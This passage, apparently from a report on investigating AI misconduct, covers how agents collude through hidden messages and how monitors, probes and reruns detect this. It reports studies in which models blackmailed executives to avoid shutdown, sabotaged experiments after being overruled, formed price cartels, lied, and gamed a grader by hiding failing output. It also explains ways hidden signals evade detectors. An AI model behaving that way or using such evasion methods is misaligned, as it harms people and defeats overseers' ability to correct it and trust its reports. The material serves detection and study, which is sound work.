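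Training can give agents both a reason to hide messages and a way to do it. According to Rose and colleagues, Mathew and colleagues showed in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024) that simple steganography can emerge from badly specified training rewards, without any instruction to hide messages. Later work has mostly extended agents' ability to hide messages once they have a reason to. For example, Rose and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rippin and colleagues in which models with coding tools carried out secure forms of steganography.

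### How detectable a hidden message can be

A detector can find hidden messages only if they differ statistically from ordinary ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies a standard result from information theory to agents. Let *P* be the distribution of ordinary messages and *Q* the distribution of messages that carry hidden content. Their relative entropy is

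ε = Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

where the sum covers every possible message *x*. It is zero when the distributions are identical. (This ε is a different quantity from the total variation distance that the same letter stood for earlier.)

Any detector amounts to a list of messages that set off an alarm. Its detection rate is the probability of that list under *Q*, and its false alarm rate is the probability of the list under *P*. The largest gap that any list can achieve is the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, which Pinsker's inequality limits to √(ε/2). Relative entropy adds up over independent messages, so for *n* of them

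detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ √(*n*ε/2)

With ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.02 for one message and 0.22 for a hundred. A longer record therefore helps, but a real detector may fall well below the limit. If hiding a message shifts some normally distributed feature of the text by 0.045 standard deviations, ε is also 0.001. The table compares the limit with the best possible detector for this case, both at a false alarm rate of 1%.

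| Messages | Ceiling on the detection rate | Best detector in this case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 23% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 18% |
| 10,000 | None | 98% |

Even the best detector needs thousands of messages here, and whoever runs it has to know which feature to measure. A monitor that sees only a quarter of the messages has a maximum detection performance half that of one that sees them all.

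Agents can also make themselves harder to detect by hiding less information in their messages. To keep every detector within 0.05 of guessing, they need ε of at most 0.005 for a single message, or 0.005/*n* for each of *n* messages. They may still be able to cause harm within that limit, since Ghanem expects one to three bits per round, such as the name of the next auction winner, to be enough for collusion. In principle, ε can be zero. Motwani and colleagues point to methods that leave the distribution of messages exactly unchanged if the agents share a secret key, in which case no amount of text is enough to detect them.

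Ghanem adds that detection fails when hidden communication stays below a certain rate, and that giving agents tools lowers this rate. By the paper's own definition, tools should raise it, because agents with more places to hide messages can send more undetected. The advice to use strict formats for tool calls still holds, because they leave less room for hidden messages.

The assumption that messages are independent matters more. Ghanem writes that positive correlation between messages makes the formula overstate what the monitor can detect, but it can also have the opposite effect. If two agents each report a coin toss and their reports always match, each agent's reports look ordinary alone, with heads half the time, but a monitor that compares the two agents will soon notice the pattern. Similarly, a monitor may detect a hidden message that looks ordinary as text by comparing messages with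 what the receiver does next.

### Reading and rewriting the messages

The easiest detector to set up is a language model that reads the agents' messages, since it needs only the transcript. Rose and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated games of blackjack with colluders and 20 control games without them. In the games with colluders, one player tracked the remaining cards and signalled to a partner when to bet heavily, using a code the pair had agreed on privately and changed for every game. Two honest players chatted at the same table.

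| Monitor | What it received besides the transcript | Collusive games flagged | Control games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | General instructions | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the threat | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and examples from similar games | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General instructions | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the threat | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
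| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and examples from similar games | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion in committee votes | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With general instructions, neither model could tell the games apart. Qwen flagged almost none of them, and Claude flagged them all. Claude classified every game correctly only when it was given examples of the same kind of signalling. A company that monitors everyday traffic will rarely have such examples, but an investigator who has already found one coded conversation can use it to search for others.

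A more active defence is to rewrite messages before delivery, which could destroy a code that depends on exact wording. Motwani and colleagues consider this insufficient because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, and with it any signal in what an agent chooses to talk about. Paraphrasing often makes the agents worse at their task, too. Mathew and colleagues also found that hidden communication could survive paraphrasing.

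*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) offers a way to measure how much hidden information remains in a text after paraphrasing. It compares how much the text helps the intended receiver with how much it helps an outside reader. In one experiment, the researchers trained a paraphraser to rewrite a model's chain of thought and rewarded it when the new version helped both about equally. This approach does not require knowing what ordinary text looks like. But a receiver may also get more from a text because it knows the subject better, so the outside reader needs the same background knowledge.

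An investigator can also use paraphrasing to test for a hidden signal, by rerunning the system with one agent's messages reworded and checking whether the joint behaviour stops. If it does, and the agents still finish their ordinary work, the exact wording probably carried a signal. If the behaviour continues, the signal may lie in the content, or there may be no signal.

### Looking for dependence between agents' actions

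Actions can reveal coordination that the text conceals. In the blackjack games, the partner's bets rose and fell with the card count, with an average correlation of 0.42, while the other players' averages were close to zero. Each game had only eight hands, so the correlation varied from −0.88 to 0.95 between games, and chance alone produces a correlation above about 0.65 in one game out of 20. A monitor applying that threshold to single games would have missed ten of the 20 colluding partners.

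The test also requires knowing that the card count matters. It does not prove that anyone sent a signal, because every player could see the cards, and a player who counted them independently would have bet the same way.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, measure the harm that a suspected group does to the team's shared goal. Their simulated tasks include assigning software tickets and transferring hospital patients, and each has a formula *F* that scores the agents' combined choices. The shortfall is

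*F*(normal choices of all agents) − *F*(suspects' actual choices, with everyone else's normal choices)

Suppose a team normally scores 90 for its ticket assignments. If the score falls to 70 when the investigator inserts two suspects' actual choices, the shortfall is 20. The investigator keeps everyone else's choices fixed so that other agents' mistakes don't count against the suspects. No rerun is needed because the formula gives the score directly.

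Nakamura and colleagues call a group collusive if the shortfall exceeds a chosen threshold. By itself, this test would also count two agents that simply chose badly, so they also use a language model to judge the messages, which can help separate a plan from a mistake. The two measures often disagreed. Agents planned in their messages to collude but then often acted normally, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A monitor would need to read the messages to detect these attempts and check the actions to avoid overstating the harm.

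They also gave two agents a private channel without telling them to misuse it. They report that most of the 19 models tested showed a tendency to collude, but some of this may have been ordinary teamwork. In one example message, an agent claims one task and suggests that its partner take another so that they "avoid duplicates and cover more ground". They describe the collusion in this example as close to zero. Investigators could still use the method on a copy of the system to see what agents do with a channel they believe is private, if they also measure the effect on the rest of the team.

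Few organisations have a formula for the team's goal, and none can score the private goals of another company's agents. Ghanem therefore proposes a detector for agents that belong to different organisations, using only their messages, tool calls and timing. It combines five kinds of evidence:

- whether knowing an agent's output helps predict the outcome, such as who wins an auction
- whether the result changes when the investigator shuffles which agent did what
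- unusual patterns of words
- unusual timing
- unusual sequences of tool calls

In the shuffling test, the investigator calculates a coordination score for the real record and for many shuffled versions of it. If only ten of 1,000 shuffled versions score at least as high as the real record, chance would produce such a strong pattern about 1% of the time.

The detector sets its alarm threshold from records of agents known to be innocent. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of those records stay below. A rate of 0.1% requires about 1,000 innocent records from similar work. Ghanem labels the numbers in the paper's results tables as illustrative placeholders, so the detector has no measured detection rate yet. Ghanem also acknowledges that agents may escape detection by signaling through their choice of which true statements to make, which leaves few statistical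 traces, or by spreading a message over several sessions when the detector examines each session separately.

### Reading the agents' internal states

A company with access to its agents' models can look for coordination in their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. The company can obtain the activations afterward by rerunning saved prompts through the models, as Raghav did. This is another reason to preserve the exact text each agent received and the model's weights.

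NARCBench, the benchmark of Rose and colleagues, contains 50 scenarios in which four agents discuss a decision and vote. In the collusive version, two agents first agree in private to push for a chosen option. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish colluders from honest agents by their activations, and it gives each agent a score. They combined the scores in several ways, one of which subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. A large result suggests that two agents differ from the rest. For example, scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6.

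Rose and colleagues report performance as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 1.00 for all four models on committee votes in subject areas left out of training. The best methods scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack games, which were not in the probe's training data.

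The results were weaker on workplace tasks such as code review and news writing, where the best method scored between 0.72 and 0.93 depending on the model. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it found only 38% of the collusive runs with Llama-3.1-70B. The false alarm rate is also uncertain because there were only 36 innocent runs of these tasks. Even if none of them crosses the threshold, the true rate could be as high as 8%.

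An investigator also does not know in advance which way of combining the scores will work. With gpt-oss-20b on the blackjack games, comparing the highest and lowest scores gave 0.40, worse than guessing, while measuring how similar the agents' activations were gave 0.99. Colluders are also harder to detect in larger groups. With Qwen3-32B, the best detection score on workplace tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.64 when the researchers placed the two colluders among eight agents instead of four.

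Telling the agents they were being evaluated lowered most of the scores slightly. Rose and colleagues report that a later study by Das and colleagues found that the probes still ranked agents well when colluders knew about the monitoring, but that a fixed threshold could miss many more colluders. Operators should therefore recheck the threshold whenever the agents' instructions change.

A more serious concern is that the probe may partly detect that an agent has secret instructions, rather than that it is colluding. The colluders had been told to collude, and those instructions were still in their context when the researchers read the activations. Rose and colleagues varied the scenarios and checked that a probe could not separate two random groups of honest agents, but neither step rules this out. A better control would give two agents a secret but harmless task, such as planning a colleague's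 birthday. Raghav found a similar problem with a probe for leaks, which also flagged disclosures that the rules permitted.

Results on agents not told to collude support this concern. Rose and colleagues used a setting by Shi and colleagues in which two agents review each other's work, but a software fault prevents them from sending enough of it to check. At least one agent approved work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. A probe trained on instructed collusion scored 0.73 at best, and three of the five methods did no better than guessing. Text monitoring would probably have done poorly too, since the agents mentioned the coordination in only two of the 229 rounds.

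Some of these rounds may not have been collusion. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement. Their labels also count a round as collusive if a single agent misbehaved, although their definition requires at least two. In a second test, based on the OpenAI message board, only four agents across 1,152 runs shared a solution, too few to measure a detector's performance. The probe performed well on instructed collusion, but there is only weak evidence that it can detect collusion that arises without instruction.

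Molinari and Bettineschi tried to detect collusion without labelled examples. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's activations into words the model is disposed to say. Just before DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in the committee scenarios, the lens showed words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse for 86 of 100 colluders, and for 33 of the same agents under honest instructions. Words of remorse differed most clearly, appearing for 51 colluders and three honest agents. The researchers selected the words partly because they were common among these colluders, so the difference would probably be smaller on new data.

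An intervention on the blackjack games gives stronger evidence that the agents use this part of their internal state. Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the representations of "hot" and "negative", two labels for the card count, inside the receiving agent. It then read 57% of negative hands as hot, up from 2%. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect.

Their detector, J-PACT, looks for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the group. Let *gᵢⱼ* measure how strongly agents *i* and *j* share a concept. In a group of four, where *k* and *l* are the other two agents, the detector calculates

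*gᵢⱼ* − (*gᵢₖ* + *gⱼₖ* + *gᵢₗ* + *gⱼₗ*) / 4

and replaces negative results with zero. A concept that the task brings to everyone's mind cancels out. The table compares J-PACT with the trained probes and with a simple score based on 18 words related to collusion. The figures are AUROC values averaged over four models.

| Detector | Committee votes | Workplace tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probes | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
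| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |
| List of 18 words | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |

J-PACT performs almost as well as the trained probes on committee votes and blackjack, without using labelled examples. It is no better than guessing on workplace tasks because it assumes that honest agents have the same role. For example, two honest reviewers on a team share ideas that the programmer does not, so they can look like conspirators. J-PACT also requires all the agents to run on the same model.

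The word list scored perfectly on blackjack, but the colluders' instructions included "signal", "scheme" and "decode", which are all on the list. The detectors may therefore have responded to the vocabulary of those instructions. Detecting that vocabulary would still help an investigator find agents with secret instructions, but it might not work on agents that developed a code in training.

J-PACT's score improves with more observations, as the theory predicts. It rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three on committee votes, and from 0.88 after one round to 0.99 after seven on blackjack. When J-PACT detected collusion in a committee, it split the four agents into the correct pairs, one colluding and one honest, in 99% of cases. However, it cannot determine which pair colluded, so the investigator has to examine both.

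### Why most alerts can be false

Even a detector that performs well in tests can produce mostly false alerts if collusion is rare. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is collusive, and a detector flags 90% of collusive exchanges and 1% of innocent ones. Among a million exchanges, it flags 90 of the 100 collusive ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts, about 0.9%, are correct.

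An operator therefore should not punish or shut down agents over a single alert. Raghav found that the probe, at a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent calls, caught 82% of the calls that leaked a secret, compared with 26% for a language model reading the transcript. But an episode typically contained about 20 calls, so if false alarms were independent, 64% of innocent episodes of that length would have at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Raghav also found that stopping at the first alarm would halt most harmless episodes, and that having a text monitor check the alarms did not solve the problem.

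A second check has to reject nearly all the innocent cases that the first one flagged. In the example above, suppose it confirms 81 of the 90 correct alerts. For at least half of the alerts it confirms to be correct, it can let through at most 81 of the 9,999 false ones, or 0.8%. Operators should measure this rate on cases that fooled the first detector, which are likely to be harder than ordinary traffic. The second check should also use a different kind of evidence. If strange wording caused the first false alarm, another model reading the same words may well make the same mistake.

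Rerunning the agents with the suspected channel switched off, or with the messages reworded, provides a different kind of evidence. Twenty reruns for every alert would take about 200,000 runs, so the operator needs a way to choose which alerts to test that takes fewer runs. The operator could, for example, collect evidence about the same pair of agents over several exchanges.

Rose and colleagues describe how to do this without raising the false alarm rate each time the monitor looks. The monitor gives each pair of agents a score of 1, then multiplies it after every exchange by how much more likely the detector's result is if the pair is coordinating than if it is innocent. This detector raises an alarm on 90% of coordinated exchanges and 1% of innocent ones, so an alarm multiplies the score by 0.9/0.01 = 90, and an exchange without an alarm multiplies it by 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. If the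 monitor accuses a pair only when the score reaches 100, the chance of ever accusing an innocent pair is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. An alarm on the first exchange raises the score to only 90, but a second alarm on the next exchange raises it to 8,100, which is enough to accuse the pair.

Even repeated alarms can be inconclusive when collusion is rare. If one pair in 10,000 colludes, and does so in every exchange, a pair with two alarms in two exchanges has a 45% chance of being guilty. A third alarm in a third exchange raises this to 99%. These figures assume that false alarms are independent. If two honest agents share an unusual habit of speech that triggers the detector every time, the second and third alarms add almost no evidence of collusion.

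The same detector is much more useful after an incident. If other evidence suggests a 20% chance that two agents colluded, one alert raises it to 96%. Investigators should therefore run detectors on the agents and period involved in the incident before searching the whole company's traffic, where an alert is much more likely to be false.

### What a detector can prove

Most of these detectors establish that two agents' messages, actions or internal states are related, but the relation may have nothing to do with communication. Suppose two copies of a model each choose among four suppliers, and both pick the same favorite 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. They will agree in 52% of cases without communicating (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), compared with 25% if all four suppliers were equally likely. An investigator who used 25% as the baseline would wrongly suspect them of coordinating.

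A better baseline comes from running the same agents on the same inputs without any contact between them. If they agree 52% of the time in isolation and 90% of the time when connected, contact accounts for the difference. An investigator who shuffles records should use records from separate runs in which the agents had the same information. If one agent's choice on Monday is compared with another's on Friday, agreement may fall because prices changed during the week.

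Contact between agents may be ordinary teamwork, so the next step is to find out whether a message had a hidden meaning. In the blackjack case, an investigator could keep the cards the same and replace the sender's remark with one from a hand with a different count. If the partner's bet changes, the partner is not simply counting the cards. The investigator can then give the same remark to a copy of the model that never took part in the private agreement. Molinari and Bettineschi made a similar comparison using the model's activations. The colluding receiver's activations contained words associated with the correct count in 41% to 62% of hands, depending on the count, compared with at most 10% for an honest copy reading the same conversation.

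Such a result shows that the receiver got something from the message that an outsider did not, but not that either agent meant to deceive anyone, since training can reward a code that no agent chose. The best evidence of a deliberate plan is a record of it, such as an instruction to collude, a private conversation in which the agents agreed on the code, or a chain of thought that explains why they should hide the code. Without such a record, an investigator can report that a hidden signal changed the agents' actions but should leave the question of intent open.

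## Testing whether the behaviour was learned in training

If misconduct stops when another model replaces the original, something about the original contributed to it. Training may have rewarded the behaviour itself, or rewarded a different behaviour from which the model generalised. It is also possible that training rewarded neither, and that the model fell back on patterns in the text it first learned from because its safety training never covered the situation. A developer needs to remove or change the training responsible in the first two cases, and add safety training for the situation in the third.

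### How training can instil misconduct

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times and software scores each attempt. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. Suppose a model writes eight versions of a board report. Two include customer numbers and score 0.9 because the scoring rule favours detail, and the other six score 0.6. The average is 0.675, so training weights each report with customer numbers by +0.225 and each of the others by −0.075. After many such rounds, the model habitually includes customer numbers, although nobody wanted it to.

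Each training update applies to the whole attempt, including the reasoning before the shortcut. If the model reasoned that a rule didn't matter because nobody would check, training strengthens that reasoning too, and it could reappear in tasks unrelated to reports. This may be one way narrow cheating grows into wider misconduct.

Behaviour learned in training for teamwork can also carry over to settings where it is unwanted. Developers train some agents to take assignments from an orchestrator, and an agent that accepts them readily will usually earn more reward. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training is an important reason its agents deferred to other agents. Limits on message length and time favour terse messages that are harder for people to read, and further pressure could lead agents to hide messages. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution could encourage agents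 to exaggerate their work or conceal it from teammates, and training agents to compete could teach them to exploit one another. Most of these effects are Anderson's predictions.

### Misconduct in simulated companies

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

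No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail on this test, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of a longer study.

Newer models still misbehave in other scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described an agent that runs experiments at an AI company, objects to one of them and is overruled by the project lead. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and interfered openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Many of those ten, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and Opus 4.8 in five, interfered without permission but told the team.

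The same model can also behave very differently from run to run. In a scenario about a founder winding up a company, GPT-5.5 helped hide a suspicious $35,000 payment from investors in one run. In another it refused to send them a misleading figure, and in a third it sent the figure but later warned them not to rely on it. A single transcript is therefore weak evidence of what training taught a model.

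Even a reliable rate of misconduct shows only that a finished model tends to misbehave, not where the tendency came from. Neither study changed how any model was trained, so a difference between two models could come from any part of their training. It could also come from the choice of scenario, since Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage case mainly by trying versions on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate for another model may mean only that they did not find the version that would have led it to sabotage. Most of the scenarios involve a single AI agent among simulated people, and a model that behaves well in them may still copy a cheating teammate.

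### Experiments that change the training

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) varied the training while keeping the starting model the same. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to selected questions on other subjects about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same code for a computer-security class, so it depended on the apparent purpose of writing the code as well as on the code itself.

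In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Its wider misbehaviour also depended on the phrase, so a tester who didn't know it would have found almost nothing wrong.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's training where cheating earned reward. As the model learned to cheat, its misconduct rose on every test they ran, including tests of behaviour it had never practised. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of runs.

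An investigator who searched that training for examples of sabotage would have found none, so the search has to include ordinary cheating, even when the incident under investigation looks different. However, the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so the study does not show how often normal training has this effect.

When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated but developed much less misconduct elsewhere. Together with the security-class result, this suggests that the spread of misconduct depends on how the model interprets its own behaviour.

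Evidence about competition comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as it can. In the Arena version, several models compete and can email one another. Andon Labs, which built the simulation, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

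Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception or power-seeking by the new model, but it still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it agreed prices with two competitors and raised those of its main drinks by about 34%. Anderson's claim that the behaviours disappeared after the training was removed is therefore only partly right.

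The two successive models being compared probably differed in more than this training, and the card's passage on Vending-Bench describes no experiment that isolates the training's effect. Opus 4.8 was also less skilled in some ways than Opus 4.7. It sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. Some of its better conduct may therefore reflect weaker bargaining, since a model that rarely haggles has fewer occasions to lie.

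The improvement did not last in the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it again lied in negotiations. In other business simulations it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs found that the share of its emails about coordination was more than double. The reversal may be due to new business training, which Anthropic said in May it was working on, or to any other change between the models.

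### Models that recognise a test

All this evidence depends on models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% where it concluded that it was being tested. If a model with these rates recognised 80% of its tests as tests, it would misbehave in about 16% of them (0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1%), less than a third of its rate in situations it believed were real.

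A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. Gemini 3.1 Pro said it suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. In Vending-Bench, Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were simulated. A test can therefore overstate misconduct as well as understate it.

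Models have become good at telling tests from real use. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to distinguish real records of its use from synthetic copies of the same tasks, the model was 79% accurate, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. Without being asked, Opus 4.8 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.3% of runs of one sabotage evaluation, and it may have suspected a test in other runs without saying so. Voiced suspicion has not risen steadily across models. Opus 4.8 expressed it less often than the older Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic reported significantly more of it in Sonnet 5 than in previous models.

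Investigators have an advantage over most testers because they have a record of real work. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely various sessions were to be tests, the model easily separated simulated sessions from 89 real ones. It had more difficulty with sessions that continued a real one and used working software tools. Most of the text in those sessions was real, which may have outweighed the few invented turns at the end. The model's difficulty with these sessions is another reason to rerun an incident from its saved records.

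### What deployers and developers can test

A company that rents a model can usually run only the first two tests in this table, because the others require access to the model's weights or training records.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open | How awareness of the test weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the model | The misconduct stops, so the original model contributed | The replacement may share the fault, or the cause lies elsewhere | The original may behave well in the copied system and hide the difference |
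| Test the model on other tasks | The misconduct recurs, so the tendency is not confined to one system | The tendency may need the original team, memory or a trigger | The model may behave well only while testers watch |
| Compare saved versions from training | The rate rises between two versions, so training between them probably contributed | The tendency may be older, or the test may not bring it out | Later versions may recognise tests more often and appear to improve |
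| Search old training runs | The behaviour occurred and earned extra reward, so training probably strengthened it | The source may be rare, or a different behaviour that spread | Less of a problem, though models also reason about how training will grade them |
| Retrain without the suspect data | The misconduct falls, so the data contributed | Other data may be enough to produce it | One version may recognise the test more often than the other |
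| Examine internal states | The model represents its action as a violation, so it is probably not a simple mistake | The method may miss the relevant signal | Researchers can measure awareness and try to suppress it |

A deployer who swaps models should keep the settings equivalent. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 did much better in Vending-Bench with its reasoning effort on "High" than on "Max". At "Max" it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, which are the units of text a model processes. It probably did worse because it ran out of context more often and had to replace older material with summaries. A deployer who changed the model and the effort together could mistake an effect of the setting for a difference between the models.

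Tests on other tasks should change the subject but keep the incentive to misbehave. For a model that puts customer numbers in board reports, testers could ask for a summary of patients' records or staff salaries and praise detailed answers. If the model also leaks there, the company can report a problem that the developer can reproduce without the company's documents. Companies that fine-tune a model before using it should also test the version they received from the developer. If that version never leaks, the company's fine-tuning is the most likely cause.

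Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. They can run the incident's inputs through each checkpoint, but they need enough runs to detect a change in how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose the leak rate rose from 5% to 20% between two checkpoints. With 20 runs each, the expected counts are one leak and four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 200 runs each, they are 10 and 40, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Even a clear rise may not show which kind of task caused it, because developers often train a model on many kinds at once.

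Records of old training runs can show which task rewarded the behaviour. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records from across training. Opus 4.7 summarised them and scored the summaries for surprising or worrying behaviour, and researchers then reviewed the results. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. For example, it chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would check.

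Anthropic found no corresponding overall increase in misconduct, but at least one case outside training looked similar. A grader read the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's transcript and stopped the model from finishing while tests were failing. The model decided that the grader was wrong. It planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough successful output to push the earlier failures out of the section the grader read.

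A sample of 300,000 records can miss very rare behaviour. Behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of episodes should appear about 300 times, but behaviour that occurs once in a million episodes has only a 26% chance of appearing at all. Even if it appears, the summary could leave it out. The reviewer may also have the same fault as the model it is checking. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar concern about Anthropic's wider alignment assessment, in which the models that judge behaviour closely resemble the one they assess.

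The developer needs to compare the rewards of training attempts that contain the behaviour with those of other attempts at the same task, because training can include the behaviour without reinforcing it. In the board-report example, leaking would have become less likely if the two reports with customer numbers had scored below the average.

Retraining without the suspect data gives stronger evidence than any search, provided the developer compares it with a control run. Both runs should start from the same checkpoint, with one omitting the suspect tasks and the other omitting an equal amount of unrelated training. If only the first run reduces the misconduct, the suspect tasks contributed. The developer should repeat each run, because random choices during training can also change the result.

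A result from one model may not hold for another. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about how an AI should behave and then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents. A dataset that is harmless for one model may therefore be harmful for a model with different earlier training.

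A model's internal states can help researchers distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internal states indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. This suggests that better instructions alone might not stop the behaviour, but it does not identify the training responsible. Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signs that it suspects a test, then rerun the test. When they did this with Opus 4.8, its behaviour changed only modestly. This gives some reassurance about its test results, as long as the method found most of the relevant signals.

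### Whether retraining works

Retraining can reliably stop a model from showing a behaviour in the test that revealed it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in simulated dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table shows the amounts of training in millions of tokens.

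| Additional training | Amount | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 | about 3% |
| More of the same examples with explanations | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

Training on good behaviour alone had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding reasons for the behaviour worked much better. Training on examples in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma was by far the most efficient, although the AI did not face the dilemma itself.

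The two kinds of training differed more in separate audits than on the test itself. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in the audits, whereas the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training against the test risky, because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the misconduct in place. Haiku 4.5, the first Claude model to score perfectly on the blackmail test, and Sonnet 4.5 were both trained on such dilemmas, so their scores are weaker evidence of good conduct than those of later models that were not.

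After a leak, a developer might train a model to leave customer numbers out of board reports. The model will probably then pass a rerun of the original task, even if it learned only that narrow rule. Tests on patients' records or salaries, kept out of the training, would show whether it learned anything more general.

Other broad methods also helped. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to safety exercises also improved behaviour in the dilemmas, even though the exercises never required the tools. By contrast, MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that safety training based on chats made their model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent.

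Kutasov and colleagues also used their results to explain why Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. They attributed it largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. This explanation fits their finding that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had shaped only the Claude character.

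Their other evidence is weaker. They argue that training for other skills was not the source, partly because misconduct kept falling during reinforcement learning. But those runs used only tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so they can show little about the effects of training on coding or business tasks. The success of extra safety training also doesn't identify the cause, since it might counteract a bad habit that came from somewhere else.

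If a reward taught the model the behaviour, the developer has to change the reward too. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating. A scoring rule that still favours customer numbers could teach the next model to leak as well. As with Opus 4.8, a model may also lose useful skills when the developer removes the harmful training.

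Anthropic's researchers remain cautious about how far such repairs extend. Kutasov and colleagues write that they do not yet know whether their methods will keep working as models improve, and that their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with the earlier study, in which some datasets improved behaviour widely and others barely improved it outside the test.

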